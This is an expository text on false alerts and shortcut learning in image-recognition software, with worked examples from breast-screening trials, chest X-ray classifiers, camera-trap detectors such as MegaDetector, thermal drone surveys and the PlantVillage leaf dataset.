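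The software's benefits also vary. In the trial that supplied Hassan's recordings, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp, from 40.4% to 54.8% (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a later trial, reported 38.4% with software and 37.7% without it. A hospital should therefore measure the gain in its own patients before accepting the extra alerts.

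Hospitals can reduce false alerts without changing the software by cleaning and inflating the bowel well, which leaves less debris and fewer wrinkles to trigger them. Hsieh and colleagues cite unpublished results in which inserting the camera with water instead of air reduced the false-alert rate from 15.6% to 4.1%.

Blood vessels can also cause false detections in chest CT scans. A CT scanner produces a stack of cross-sections through the body. A vessel that crosses one of them at a right angle appears as a small round spot, much like a nodule (a lump that may be an early lung cancer). The vessel continues through the neighbouring cross-sections as a branching tube, while a nodule soon ends. A detector that analyses one cross-section at a time cannot use this difference.

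Seeing the whole vessel helps less when the disease is a change in the vessel's shape, such as an aneurysm, which is a bulge in an artery. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes false alerts on brain scans, including a harmless funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off and an artery that splits in two and rejoins.

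### Hospitals and markings as shortcuts in chest X-rays

A classifier can also learn to recognise the treatment for a disease instead of the disease itself. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a drain. A classifier that has learned to recognise drains will score well on these pictures but miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested for this on two large public collections and found that performance fell when the test left out pictures with drains.

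A neural network can use clues about which hospital took an X-ray as a shortcut to a diagnosis. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Its networks could identify which system an X-ray came from almost without error. In three of five comparisons, networks trained to detect pneumonia did worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training images.

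A program scores higher by recognising the hospital when some hospitals have many more cases than others, just as recognising depots raised the score in the earlier truck example. Recognising the hospital does not help the program tell sick patients from healthy ones within a single hospital.

Researchers created a similar shortcut early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they often took images of infected and uninfected patients from different sources. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published studies took their X-rays of uninfected patients from a collection of children aged one to five. If the infected patients were adults, a program could do very well by telling adults from young children.

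*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined programs that had seemed highly accurate at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The programs relied partly on markings near the edges of the X-rays, and were much less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals. One possible remedy is to keep only the lungs in each picture before classifying it, as in *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020). This removes printed letters, but a program could still rely on differences between toddlers' and adults' lungs.

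A program may need a new threshold at a new hospital even if it works well there. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a recent test of a Google program for reading mammograms, which are X-ray pictures of the breast. The test used 115,973 mammograms from five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and counted cancers found over 39 months. The program detected 54.1% of them, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the first reader. At these rates, the program would find about two more cancers and raise about nine more false alerts per 1,000 women.

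The researchers then ran the program on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. A hospital that had installed the program with the old threshold would not have got the accuracy it expected.

### Early software for breast screening

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for regular mammograms. If a woman's mammogram looks suspicious, the programme calls her back for further tests. Doctors call this a "recall", which is unrelated to the recall that measures the share of targets found.

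American clinics adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms long before modern neural networks. The software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided what to do about them. *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) compared readings with and without the software, using records of more than 222,000 women from 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities had the software.

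When radiologists used computer-aided detection software to read mammograms, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*. That is 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The biopsy rate rose by 19.7%, but the cancer detection rate did not change.

The facilities had chosen whether to buy the software, so other differences between them could have affected the comparison. Other studies were more favourable. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, a group led by Gromet found that the software helped a radiologist working alone find more cancers with only a small increase in callbacks. But in 2015, when the software had been in wide use for years, Lehman and colleagues found in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital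 Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that it brought no improvement with newer digital equipment either.

### The Swedish and German studies

MASAI, in southwest Sweden, was the first randomised trial of modern software in a screening programme. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read every examination in the control group. In the other group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas in the images.

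PRAIM, a German study, was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, and each decided case by case whether to use the software. An examination belonged to the software group if at least one radiologist used the software.

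| Per 1,000 women | MASAI, with software | MASAI, without | PRAIM, with software | PRAIM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | about 15 | about 15 | 31 | 33 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The German figures are statistically adjusted because some radiologists used the software mainly for examinations it had already tagged as normal and read the rest in another program. Before the adjustment, radiologists called back 44.5 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.4 without it. After the adjustment, the figures were 37.4 and 38.3. The extra cancers appear with or without the adjustment, but the conclusion that callbacks did not rise depends on it. MASAI avoids this problem because women were assigned to its groups at random.

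MASAI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. PRAIM did not measure the total saving, but radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody read the normal-tagged examinations, which made up 57% of the total, radiologists would still find 16.7% more cancers than without the software and call back 15% fewer women. But they would miss 20 cancers that radiologists in the software group found despite a normal tag.

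Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between two screenings, or within two years of the last one. They include tumours that readers missed and tumours that grew after the images were taken. In the MASAI trial, they were 12% less common with the software, but this difference may be due to chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the difference as a proven reduction.

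The trial's designers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in missed cancers. The method met that standard, so it reduced work without causing many more cancers to be missed.

### Why the newer software did better

The early programs looked for patterns that engineers had described, such as clusters of bright specks. The networks in PRAIM learned from more than two million images, with labels confirmed by biopsy results and later screenings. The developers also set a strict threshold, so the software raised an alert on only 1.5% of examinations.

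PRAIM also changed the timing of alerts, so that radiologists first read the images without any marks. If they judged an examination normal but the software had scored it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 callbacks and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of these callbacks found cancer, compared with 15% of all callbacks in the study.

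Differences between countries make it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the software. The American facilities called back almost 10% of healthy women even without the software, while the Swedish programme called back 1.5%. European programmes also usually have two readers, who discuss the case if they disagree.

Newer versions of an AI model may not be better at recognising the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one. The later version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result.

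### Earlier pictures, the other breast, age and symptoms

A radiologist rarely judges a spot on its own. A lump that looked the same two years ago is less worrying than a new one. The two breasts are usually fairly symmetrical, so a dense patch on only one side deserves attention. The radiologist also has two pictures of each breast, taken from different angles. Overlapping tissue can look like a lump in one but usually separates in the other.

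The German software combines scores from the current pictures with scores from earlier ones when they exist. Eisemann and colleagues did not measure how much the earlier pictures helped, but their results for women screened without the software show how much harder a first examination is to judge.

| Women screened without software | Called back per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 | Share of callbacks that found cancer |
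|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 96.5 | 7.8 | 8% |
| Later screening | 25.7 | 5.2 | 20% |
| Aged 50 to 59 | 46.7 | 5.1 | 11% |
| Aged 60 to 69 | 27.4 | 6.5 | 24% |

Radiologists called back nearly four times as many women at first screenings as at later ones, though cancer was only one and a half times as common. The lack of earlier images for comparison is probably one reason. Another is that first screenings find harmless lumps that doctors check once and then leave alone. The comparison by age partly reflects the same effect, because women in Germany usually start screening at 50.

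Some of these callbacks can be avoided even without earlier pictures. In the NHS test, Google's program did especially well on first screenings, with 39.3% fewer callbacks and 8.8% more cancers found.

A positive result is more likely to be correct in a woman with symptoms, because she is more likely to have cancer before anyone reads the image. In the MASAI trial, readers using the software found 80.5% of cancers and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. About 8 women in 1,000 had cancer, so roughly 30% of callbacks were correct. At a clinic for women with lumps where one in ten patients had cancer, the same accuracy would make about 86% of positive results correct. In practice, accuracy would also change, since cancers that cause symptoms tend to be larger. A hospital should therefore test a threshold from a screening programme on patients with symptoms before using it for them.

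### When the software gives bad advice

Radiologists may follow the software even when the image contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them ratings, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that the radiologists were right about 80% of the time when they received correct suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced readers, 25% for moderately experienced readers and 46% for very experienced readers. These figures do not show how often the same readers would have been wrong without any suggestions.

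The study of brain aneurysms did include readings without software, as nine readers judged 20 scans with and without its marks. When the software had marked a false aneurysm, the least experienced readers rated the scan clearly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The most experienced readers did so 19 times both with and without the marks. Experience protected readers better in this experiment than in the mammography one, but with so few readers the difference may be due to chance.

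Warnings and training do not seem to be enough to stop clinicians from following a system's wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Sánchez reports that wrong advice also misled physicians with AI training.

Having radiologists commit to an answer before they see the alert looks more promising. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts that appeared after their own reading, so they were not accepting alerts automatically. But some of the rejected alerts may have been real cancers, and the study did not compare this order with showing the marks at the start.

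Radiologists can, by contrast, see the German software's "normal" tag before they read the images. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce false alarms by making readers less likely to call back a healthy woman. It could also make them less careful. In the software group, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 normal-tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where nobody saw the tag, they found 25 in 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. This is only weak evidence of less careful reading, because the cancer counts are small and the groups were not randomised, but a hospital that uses such tags should check for the same pattern.

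### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Some alerts correctly identify a cancer that would never have made the patient ill, because it grows very slowly or not at all, or because the patient dies of something else first. This is called overdiagnosis. A biopsy confirms the cancer, so studies count the alert as a correct detection, but the patient goes through treatment without benefiting. Doctors treat nearly everyone who is diagnosed, so they usually cannot tell which patients would have stayed well without treatment.

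Much of the concern is about ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cases become invasive cancer and others never do. In PRAIM, detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 cases per 1,000 women with the software. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. DCIS therefore made up more than half of the extra cancers detected.

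The extra cancers found in MASAI also have several possible explanations. The total of screening-detected and interval cancers was about 8.0 per 1,000 women with the software and 6.8 without it. If the software had only found cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, the two totals would be equal. The excess of 1.2 per 1,000 must consist of cancers found more than one screening round early, cancers that would never have appeared, and chance differences between the groups.

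*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that detecting the extra cancers was probably a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez notes that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, and considers the effect on both unknown. Sánchez's view is better supported, since a small invasive tumour can grow too slowly to cause harm.

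Measuring overdiagnosis directly would take many years. Researchers can follow a screened group and an unscreened one and compare the total number of cancers diagnosed in each. At first the screened group will have more, because screening leads to earlier diagnoses. If the unscreened group never catches up, the remaining difference is an estimate of overdiagnosis. Stopping too early makes the estimate too high. If people in the unscreened group start getting screened during the follow-up, overdiagnosed cancers among them make the estimate too low.

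Researchers also disagree about what to divide the difference by. Suppose that after 15 years doctors have diagnosed 130 cancers in the screened group, 90 of them at screening, and 120 cancers in an unscreened group of the same size. The ten extra cancers are 11% of those found at screening and 8% of all cancers in the screened group. Both percentages are correct, but a woman deciding whether to attend may find the first more useful because it estimates the chance that a cancer found at screening would never have harmed her.

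A detector cannot learn this distinction from more training images of the usual kind, because their labels come from biopsies, which show whether cells are cancerous but not how they would have developed without treatment. The alerts that German radiologists rejected may provide some evidence, because the women concerned were not treated at the time. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out over two to three years how many of these women develop cancer.

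## Wildlife surveys

Biologists count many wild animals with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when they sense heat or movement. Wind and warm air rising from the ground also trigger them. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) estimates that about 70% of the pictures contain no animal. It describes a detector, now called MegaDetector, that marks animals in camera trap pictures without naming the species. Current versions also mark people and vehicles.

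The Idaho Department of Fish and Game had 4.8 million pictures. The project owner estimated that setting aside those without a confident detection removed about 80% of them from manual review. That left about 960,000, which would take more than 500 hours to check at two seconds each.

### The same stump in thousands of pictures

A stump in front of a camera trap appears in every picture. If the detector mistakes it for an animal once, it will probably do so again whenever the light is similar, as the wildfire system did with islands. One stump can therefore cause thousands of false alerts. In Idaho, the detector repeatedly mistook branches and rocks for animals.

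A stump mistaken for an animal never moves, so its false alerts all have nearly the same box, and a person can reject them all at once. MegaDetector's *postprocessing.repeat_detection_elimination* package compares the boxes from each camera and flags any position where nearly identical boxes appear more than a set number of times. It then saves a sample picture for each flagged position. A person removes the samples that show real animals, and a second program deletes all the detections at the remaining positions.

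If a camera produces 3,000 alerts for a stump, 800 for a branch and 60 for a sleeping deer, a reviewer can check one sample of each instead of all 3,860 alerts, and keep those for the deer. Without the reviewer, the program would delete the deer alerts too. The software can skip the review, but MegaDetector's documentation advises against this.

Even with a reviewer, the program can remove a detection of a real animal. If a fox sits in front of the stump and its box nearly matches the stump's, the program removes the fox's detection with the rest of the group. The software can show the reviewer several detections from each group, which makes the fox easier to notice. Users can also exempt high-scoring detections from removal, but this also keeps any high-scoring detections of the stump.

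### Cameras in new places

A fixed background also makes it easy for a classifier to learn shortcuts. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured this effect using 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained classifiers on pictures from ten cameras, then tested them on pictures taken by the same cameras on other days and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training.

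| Input to the classifier | Wrong at familiar cameras | Wrong at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19% | 41% |
| Animal cropped out of the picture | 8% | 20% |

Cropping halved the errors, but the classifier was still more than twice as likely to be wrong at a new camera as at one of the ten it was trained on. The mix of species was similar at both sets of cameras, so it probably does not explain the gap. Training on all the pictures from the ten cameras, instead of a quarter of them, raised accuracy on cropped animals at new cameras only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

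Detectors lost less accuracy at new cameras. Their average precision fell from about 77 to 71 out of 100, and the gap almost vanished when the researchers used the most confident detection from each burst of pictures. This supports the approach in Idaho, where the team used one general detector and planned to train a separate classifier on local species. But the 2018 detectors were far from ready for unsupervised use. At a threshold low enough to find 95% of the animals, their precision was 1%, or 99 false alerts for each correct one.

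*Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) repeated the comparison with animals cropped by MegaDetector, and classifiers still did about 15% worse at the new cameras. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), which adapts models to British wildlife, describes new locations as a persistent difficulty. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) recommends testing models at unseen sites before using them in the field.

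### Using a month of pictures

The fixed background can also help. *Context R-CNN* (Beery, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that uses up to a month of pictures from the same camera. An ordinary detector first processes these pictures and stores a numerical summary of what it finds, with the time and position. For each possible object in a new picture, the model retrieves similar summaries and combines them with the object's pixels before classifying it. A clear picture of a warthog on a trail can help the model recognise a half-hidden warthog there a week later.

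The team tested it on cameras not used in training. Average precision rose from 37.9 to 55.9 in Tanzania's Serengeti and from 56.8 to 76.3 in the American pictures. In the Serengeti, a version limited to one minute of pictures achieved most of the gain, reaching 50.3, while a month of pictures raised this to 55.6. Comparing the animals within a single picture was enough to reach 44.9, because many of them live in herds.

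The system also stores summaries from empty pictures, so it can learn that a certain rock is always there. The model produced fewer false alerts at every threshold with these summaries than without them. It can also use earlier pictures of a resting gazelle as evidence that the gazelle is real, which a filter that deletes every repeated box cannot do.

Beery and colleagues' model, which uses other pictures from the same camera as context, seemed to produce more false alerts at high confidence scores than an ordinary detector. But of its 100 most confident detections in pictures that people had labelled empty, 97 were real animals that the labellers had missed. The other three were all the same tree, which the model misclassified as a giraffe. The researchers warn that one confident mistake could affect other detections at the same camera. Because the model uses pictures taken after the one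 it is examining, it suits surveys better than live alerts.

### MegaDetector and SpeciesNet today

MegaDetector's user guide recommends version 1000-redwood, released in July 2025, as the most accurate, but most outside tests used older versions. The guide lists four tests of version 5a, by WildEye and by teams led by Clarfeld, Zampetti and Pestell. Fennell et al. (2022) tested version 4 in *Use of object detection in camera trap image identification*.

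| Test | Precision for animals | Recall for animals | False alerts per 100 correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildEye, 2022 | 97.3% | 99.2% | 3 |
| Clarfeld, 2023 | 92.6% | 91.5% | 8 |
| Zampetti, 2024 | 98% | 90% | 2 |
| Pestell, 2025 | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| Fennell, 2022 | 82% | 92% | 22 |

The guide gives 95% precision for the Fennell test, but the paper reports 82%, which means about four times as many false alerts. Even so, the detector cut manual processing time by a factor of 8.4.

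The guide also cites a much worse result from a test in Vietnam, where version 4 removed 64% of the pictures, including 37% of those with animals. The developers tell users to try the program on their own pictures first. They say it works poorly on animals on the surface of water and on pictures from small-animal cameras that point downwards.

MegaDetector began at Microsoft, which develops a separate version 6. Microsoft describes a much smaller version 6 model as about as accurate as version 5. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) reports that version 6 did worse in an internal test, but gives no figures.

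Automated filtering can leave much for people to check. In *MammAlps* (2025), a collection of wildlife videos from the Swiss Alps, MegaDetector reduced 3,794 recordings to 1,961. The team still had to remove false tracks, including one of a rock, and found that the detector often lost animals when something blocked the view.

SpeciesNet, a free classifier from Google, identifies the animals that MegaDetector finds. It has 2,498 categories and was trained on more than 65 million pictures. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports Google's own results on camera-trap projects held back from training. The system found 99.4% of the pictures with animals. It named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were correct. At these rates, it would name the right species in about 780 of 1,000 animal pictures and the wrong one in about 45. Most of the rest would get a broader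 label such as "cat family". These figures don't include false alerts on empty pictures.

An average of 94.5% is also a poor guide to performance on rare species. Suppose a survey has 20,000 pictures of deer and 20 of lynx. If the classifier labels 0.5% of the deer as lynx and recognises 18 of the real lynx, only 18 of its 118 lynx labels, or 15%, are correct.

Google's *SpeciesNet* can use location to rule out some mistakes. According to its page, it might report a kangaroo in England if the user doesn't say where the pictures come from. Once the user enters a country or an American state, the program checks its first choice against a list of species ruled out there. If the species is on the list, the program gives a broader group instead, so "kangaroo" might become "mammal".

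This is safer than setting the species' probability to zero and naming the next most likely species, as in the earlier wolf example, because the picture remains marked as an animal. The output file also keeps the original guesses, so someone looking for escaped or newly arrived animals can search those guesses. However, the filter would not remove the 100 false lynx in a country where lynx live, even if the nearest real one were 500 kilometres away.

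### Hot rocks, ice and waves

MegaDetector's developers do not intend it for aerial pictures, in which different objects can be mistaken for animals. Many aerial surveys use thermal cameras, which show warm bodies as bright spots, even at night. But an animal stands out only if its surface is warmer or colder than its surroundings, and sunshine can heat rocks and bare ground to about the same temperature as the animal.

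Burke, Rashman and colleagues (2018) tested this in a Tanzanian woodland in March 2017 (*Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data*). Students posing as poachers hid in the bush while a drone flew overhead. A program selected the hottest 1% of pixels, then kept patches that contrasted with their surroundings and were the right size for a person. These are the results from a height of 100 metres.

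| Site and time | People found | Other detections | Other detections per person found | Main problem besides vegetation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1, 16:06 | 3 of 23 | 114 | 38 | Hot ground, branches |
| Site 1, 18:46 | 8 of 15 | 49 | 6 | Haze, branches |
| Site 1, 19:02 | 11 of 15 | 8 | 0.7 | Hot rocks |
| Site 1, 07:32 | 18 of 22 | 8 | 0.4 | None |
| Site 2, 19:12 | 7 of 25 | 424 | 61 | Hot rocks |
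| Site 2, 07:23 | 11 of 11 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Site 2, 19:12, next flight | 4 of 7 | 341 | 85 | Branches, hot rocks |

The last two flights took place on the same day at the same site. In the morning, the program found everyone without a false alert. In the evening, it produced 85 other detections for each person it found, because rocks and branches had kept the day's heat. Some detections were repeats, because the camera's jerky movement made the program count objects twice. Checking all 345 detections from the six-minute flight at five seconds each would take 29 minutes.

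Burke and colleagues could tell the false detections from real people by eye, but the program also missed people who were under trees or next to hot rocks. Flying at dawn reduces both kinds of error, at least those caused by hot ground. Small or well-insulated animals could be harder to detect than the people in this study.

Thermal cameras should work well for finding seals on sea ice because the seals are warmer than their surroundings, but patches of dirty ice can also warm up in the sun. In ordinary pictures, a shadow or a hole in the ice can look like a dark seal. ACT-IAC (2022), an American forum for government and the technology industry, lists a government goal of reducing false positives in ice-seal surveys to below 50% while keeping accuracy above 90%. If the 50% is the share of alerts that are false, the goal allows almost one false alert for each correct one. The goal also suggests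 that earlier programs did worse and that people spent a lot of time checking pictures after each survey.

Image recognition software can mistake features such as breaking waves and sun glare on the water for whales. A wave changes shape within seconds, so a second picture taken moments later can rule out many waves, though a real whale may also dive in the meantime. Glare depends on the angle between the sun and the camera, so changing the time or direction of the flight can reduce it. Wind and ice vary between survey days, so operators should measure precision separately for calm and rough conditions.

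### Correcting a count

An ecologist can correct a count for false alerts and misses if the detector's precision and recall are known:

corrected count = detections × precision / recall

If a detector makes 1,000 detections with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6, about 800 of them are real. These are 60% of the animals in the pictures, so the corrected count is 800 / 0.6, or about 1,333.

The correction can be wrong when precision differs between habitats. Suppose precision is 95% on grassland and 65% on rocky ground, with 60% recall in both. In the first year, half of the detections come from each habitat, so average precision is 80%. In the second year, more come from rocky ground, so average precision falls below 80%.

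| | Grassland | Rocky ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: detections | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Corrected with each habitat's precision | 792 | 542 | 1,333 |
| Corrected with the average precision | 667 | 667 | 1,333 |
| Year 2: detections | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Corrected with each habitat's precision | 317 | 867 | 1,183 |
| Corrected with the average precision | 267 | 1,067 | 1,333 |

In the first year, the average gives the right total but does not show that grassland has more animals. In the second year, it also does not show an 11% decline.

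Precision can change even within one habitat, so it needs checking in every survey. If the number of animals halves but the rocks mistaken for animals stay where they are, the survey produces 400 correct detections and the same 200 false ones. Precision drops from 80% to 67%, and the true count is 667 animals. Someone who still used 80% would estimate 800, making a 50% decline look like a 40% one.

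Recall adds more uncertainty. If the 60% recall estimate came from finding 30 of 50 known animals, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 73%. The corrected count would then range from roughly 1,100 to 1,700, even if the precision were known exactly.

The formula also estimates only the number of animals visible in the pictures. If a quarter of the whales in an area are near the surface at any moment, 100 visible whales suggest about 400 in total. Camera traps can instead lead to overcounting, because one deer can walk past the same camera 20 times. Estimating the population from those pictures requires a further method, such as recognising individuals by their markings.

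### When a false record puts a species on the map

Many surveys record only where a species lives. In these surveys, a single false record can do more damage than in a count, because one record is enough to mark a place as occupied. Motus' *false detections* page shows an example from radio tracking. Receivers picked up a tagged silver-haired bat in Ontario on several consecutive days, apparently in Dakota four days later, and back in Ontario two days after that. The bat could not have flown that fast, so the Dakota record was false. A camera trap picture of an untagged animal can't be checked this way.

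Suppose a species lives at 30 of 100 sites, and a biologist checks each site five times. Each check has a 50% chance of recording the species at an occupied site and a 5% chance of falsely recording it at an empty one. The biologist will get at least one record at about 29 of the occupied sites and about 16 of the 70 empty ones, so the species will seem to live at about 45 sites.

An occupancy model estimates the share of sites where a species lives, including sites where nobody recorded it. It uses repeated checks to estimate how often the survey misses the species. The basic version treats every record as correct, so if false detections have already inflated the number of sites with records, the model can only raise it further. It also tends to make the species appear widespread and hard to detect.

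Other versions allow for false records. For a site with records on y of K checks, they calculate the chance of that result as

ψ × p^y × (1 − p)^(K − y) + (1 − ψ) × f^y × (1 − f)^(K − y)

where ψ is the share of sites that are occupied, p is the chance of a record on each check at an occupied site, and f is the chance at an empty one. The first part covers the possibility that the species is there, and the second the possibility that it is not. A computer searches for the values of ψ, p and f that best fit the results from all the sites. With the values in the example, the probability that a site is occupied depends on the number of records as follows.

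| Checks with a record, out of five | Probability that the species is there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 99% |

A single record is now weak evidence, while two are fairly convincing. But ecologists cannot tell from the records alone which sites are occupied. The formula fits equally well if 70% of sites are occupied and the chance of a record is 5% at occupied sites and 50% at empty ones. Ecologists can rule this out by assuming that records are more common where the species lives. Better still, they can have a person verify some of the records, which gives the model some sites where occupancy is known.

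The model also treats each check as new evidence, as the wildfire system did, so if a stump causes a false record on all five checks, the model will give a probability close to 1 that a fox lives there. It is therefore essential to remove repeated detections first. For a rare species, it is also worth having an expert look at the best picture from every site with a record, which means 45 pictures in the example.

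## Crop monitoring

Farmers use image recognition to identify diseases on leaves, find struggling patches in a field and aim weedkiller. Governments use it to check which crops farmers are growing.

### Leaf photographs and PlantVillage

PlantVillage is a public collection of about 54,000 photographs of single leaves from 14 crops. The photographers picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and photographed it outdoors with the same digital camera. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained classifiers to choose among 38 combinations of crop and disease, including healthy leaves. The best classifier correctly classified 99.35% of the pictures held back from training.

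Researchers tested a classifier on 121 pictures they had collected from websites such as those of agricultural advice services. It was right 31.4% of the time, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 47.9% when they told it which crop was in the picture. This is reasonable help to give, since growers know what they planted, but it also raises the accuracy of random guessing to 27% for crops with at least two possible answers.

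The background cannot fully explain the fall in accuracy, because the classifier in the web test was trained on pictures of leaves with the background removed. Mohanty and colleagues expected that a larger and more varied set of pictures would be enough to raise accuracy substantially.

In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) suspected a fault in the pictures themselves. Noyan trained a simple classifier on only eight pixels from each picture, one at each corner and one in the middle of each side. It identified the correct crop and disease in 49.0% of the pictures held back from training, without using the leaf. The same method scored 11.7% on handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%, so it does not score well on every image collection.

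Lighting and background evidently differed between diseases, perhaps because the photographers worked through one kind of leaf at a time. Lighting also affects how the leaf looks, so cutting away the background does not remove these differences. To show this, Noyan trained classifiers on a single number, the amount of blur. They scored 11.7% with whole pictures and 10.0% with the leaf alone. This is weaker evidence than the eight-pixel test because PlantVillage has far more pictures of some diseases than of others, so a program that always named the most common one would also beat the 2.6% expected from random guessing.

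Adding pictures from elsewhere can create a new shortcut. Noyan describes an extended collection of 58 classes, 18 with only field pictures and 28 with only laboratory pictures. A classifier could rule out many classes just by recognising whether a picture came from a field or a laboratory.

Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, tried to train a classifier to ignore the background. In later training, a third of the pictures were originals, a third showed the leaf on black, and a third showed it on blurred random noise. On a 15-class version of PlantVillage, the classifier was right 98.97% of the time with original pictures, 96.62% with the leaf alone and 23.58% with the leaf hidden. Random guessing would score 6.7%, and always naming the most common disease would score about 16%. Some of the remaining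 accuracy may come from the leaf's outline, which was still visible in some pictures. The published comparison covers only the finished classifier, so it does not show how much the extra training helped. The team also did not test the classifier in a field.

### Tests on harder pictures

*Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025) compares models on pictures from real fields. EfficientNet-B0, the type of network that Molhi and colleagues used, reached an average F1 score of 34 out of 100 after training on PlantVillage. ViT-B-16, a newer type of network, reached 61. CLIP, which matched the pictures to written descriptions of the diseases, did best with 66.

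Several of the networks often labelled potato late blight as early blight. Late blight can spread through a field very quickly, so a farmer who trusted the wrong label might respond too slowly. A more general alert for "diseased potato" would have been correct in these cases.

General vision-language models have done worse than specialised classifiers. Ranario (2025), in *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?*, tested them on 26 collections of farm pictures showing diseases, pests and plant species. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right about 62% of the time when it could choose from a list of answers. Without a list, every model did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer. Pests and damage were the hardest to identify.

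A classifier trained for each collection scored over 95%. But results from PlantVillage show that such a score can be a poor guide to accuracy on another farm, and a model with no training on a collection cannot have learned that collection's shortcuts. The gap between the trained classifiers and the untrained model may therefore be smaller in a farmer's own field. Google has also released newer models since this test.

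Written descriptions of disease symptoms can help these models. *SAGE* (2026) supplied them for each disease, with every claim linked to a quotation from a web page, and accuracy rose by an average of 16.2 percentage points across four crops.

Mahmood, Yu and Anwer (2026), in *AgriChain*, trained a model on about 11,000 leaf pictures with explanations checked by experts. It classified 73.1% of 1,000 test pictures correctly, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Its F1 score was 0.66 when common diseases counted for more but only 0.47 when every disease counted equally, so it probably did much better on common diseases than on rare ones.

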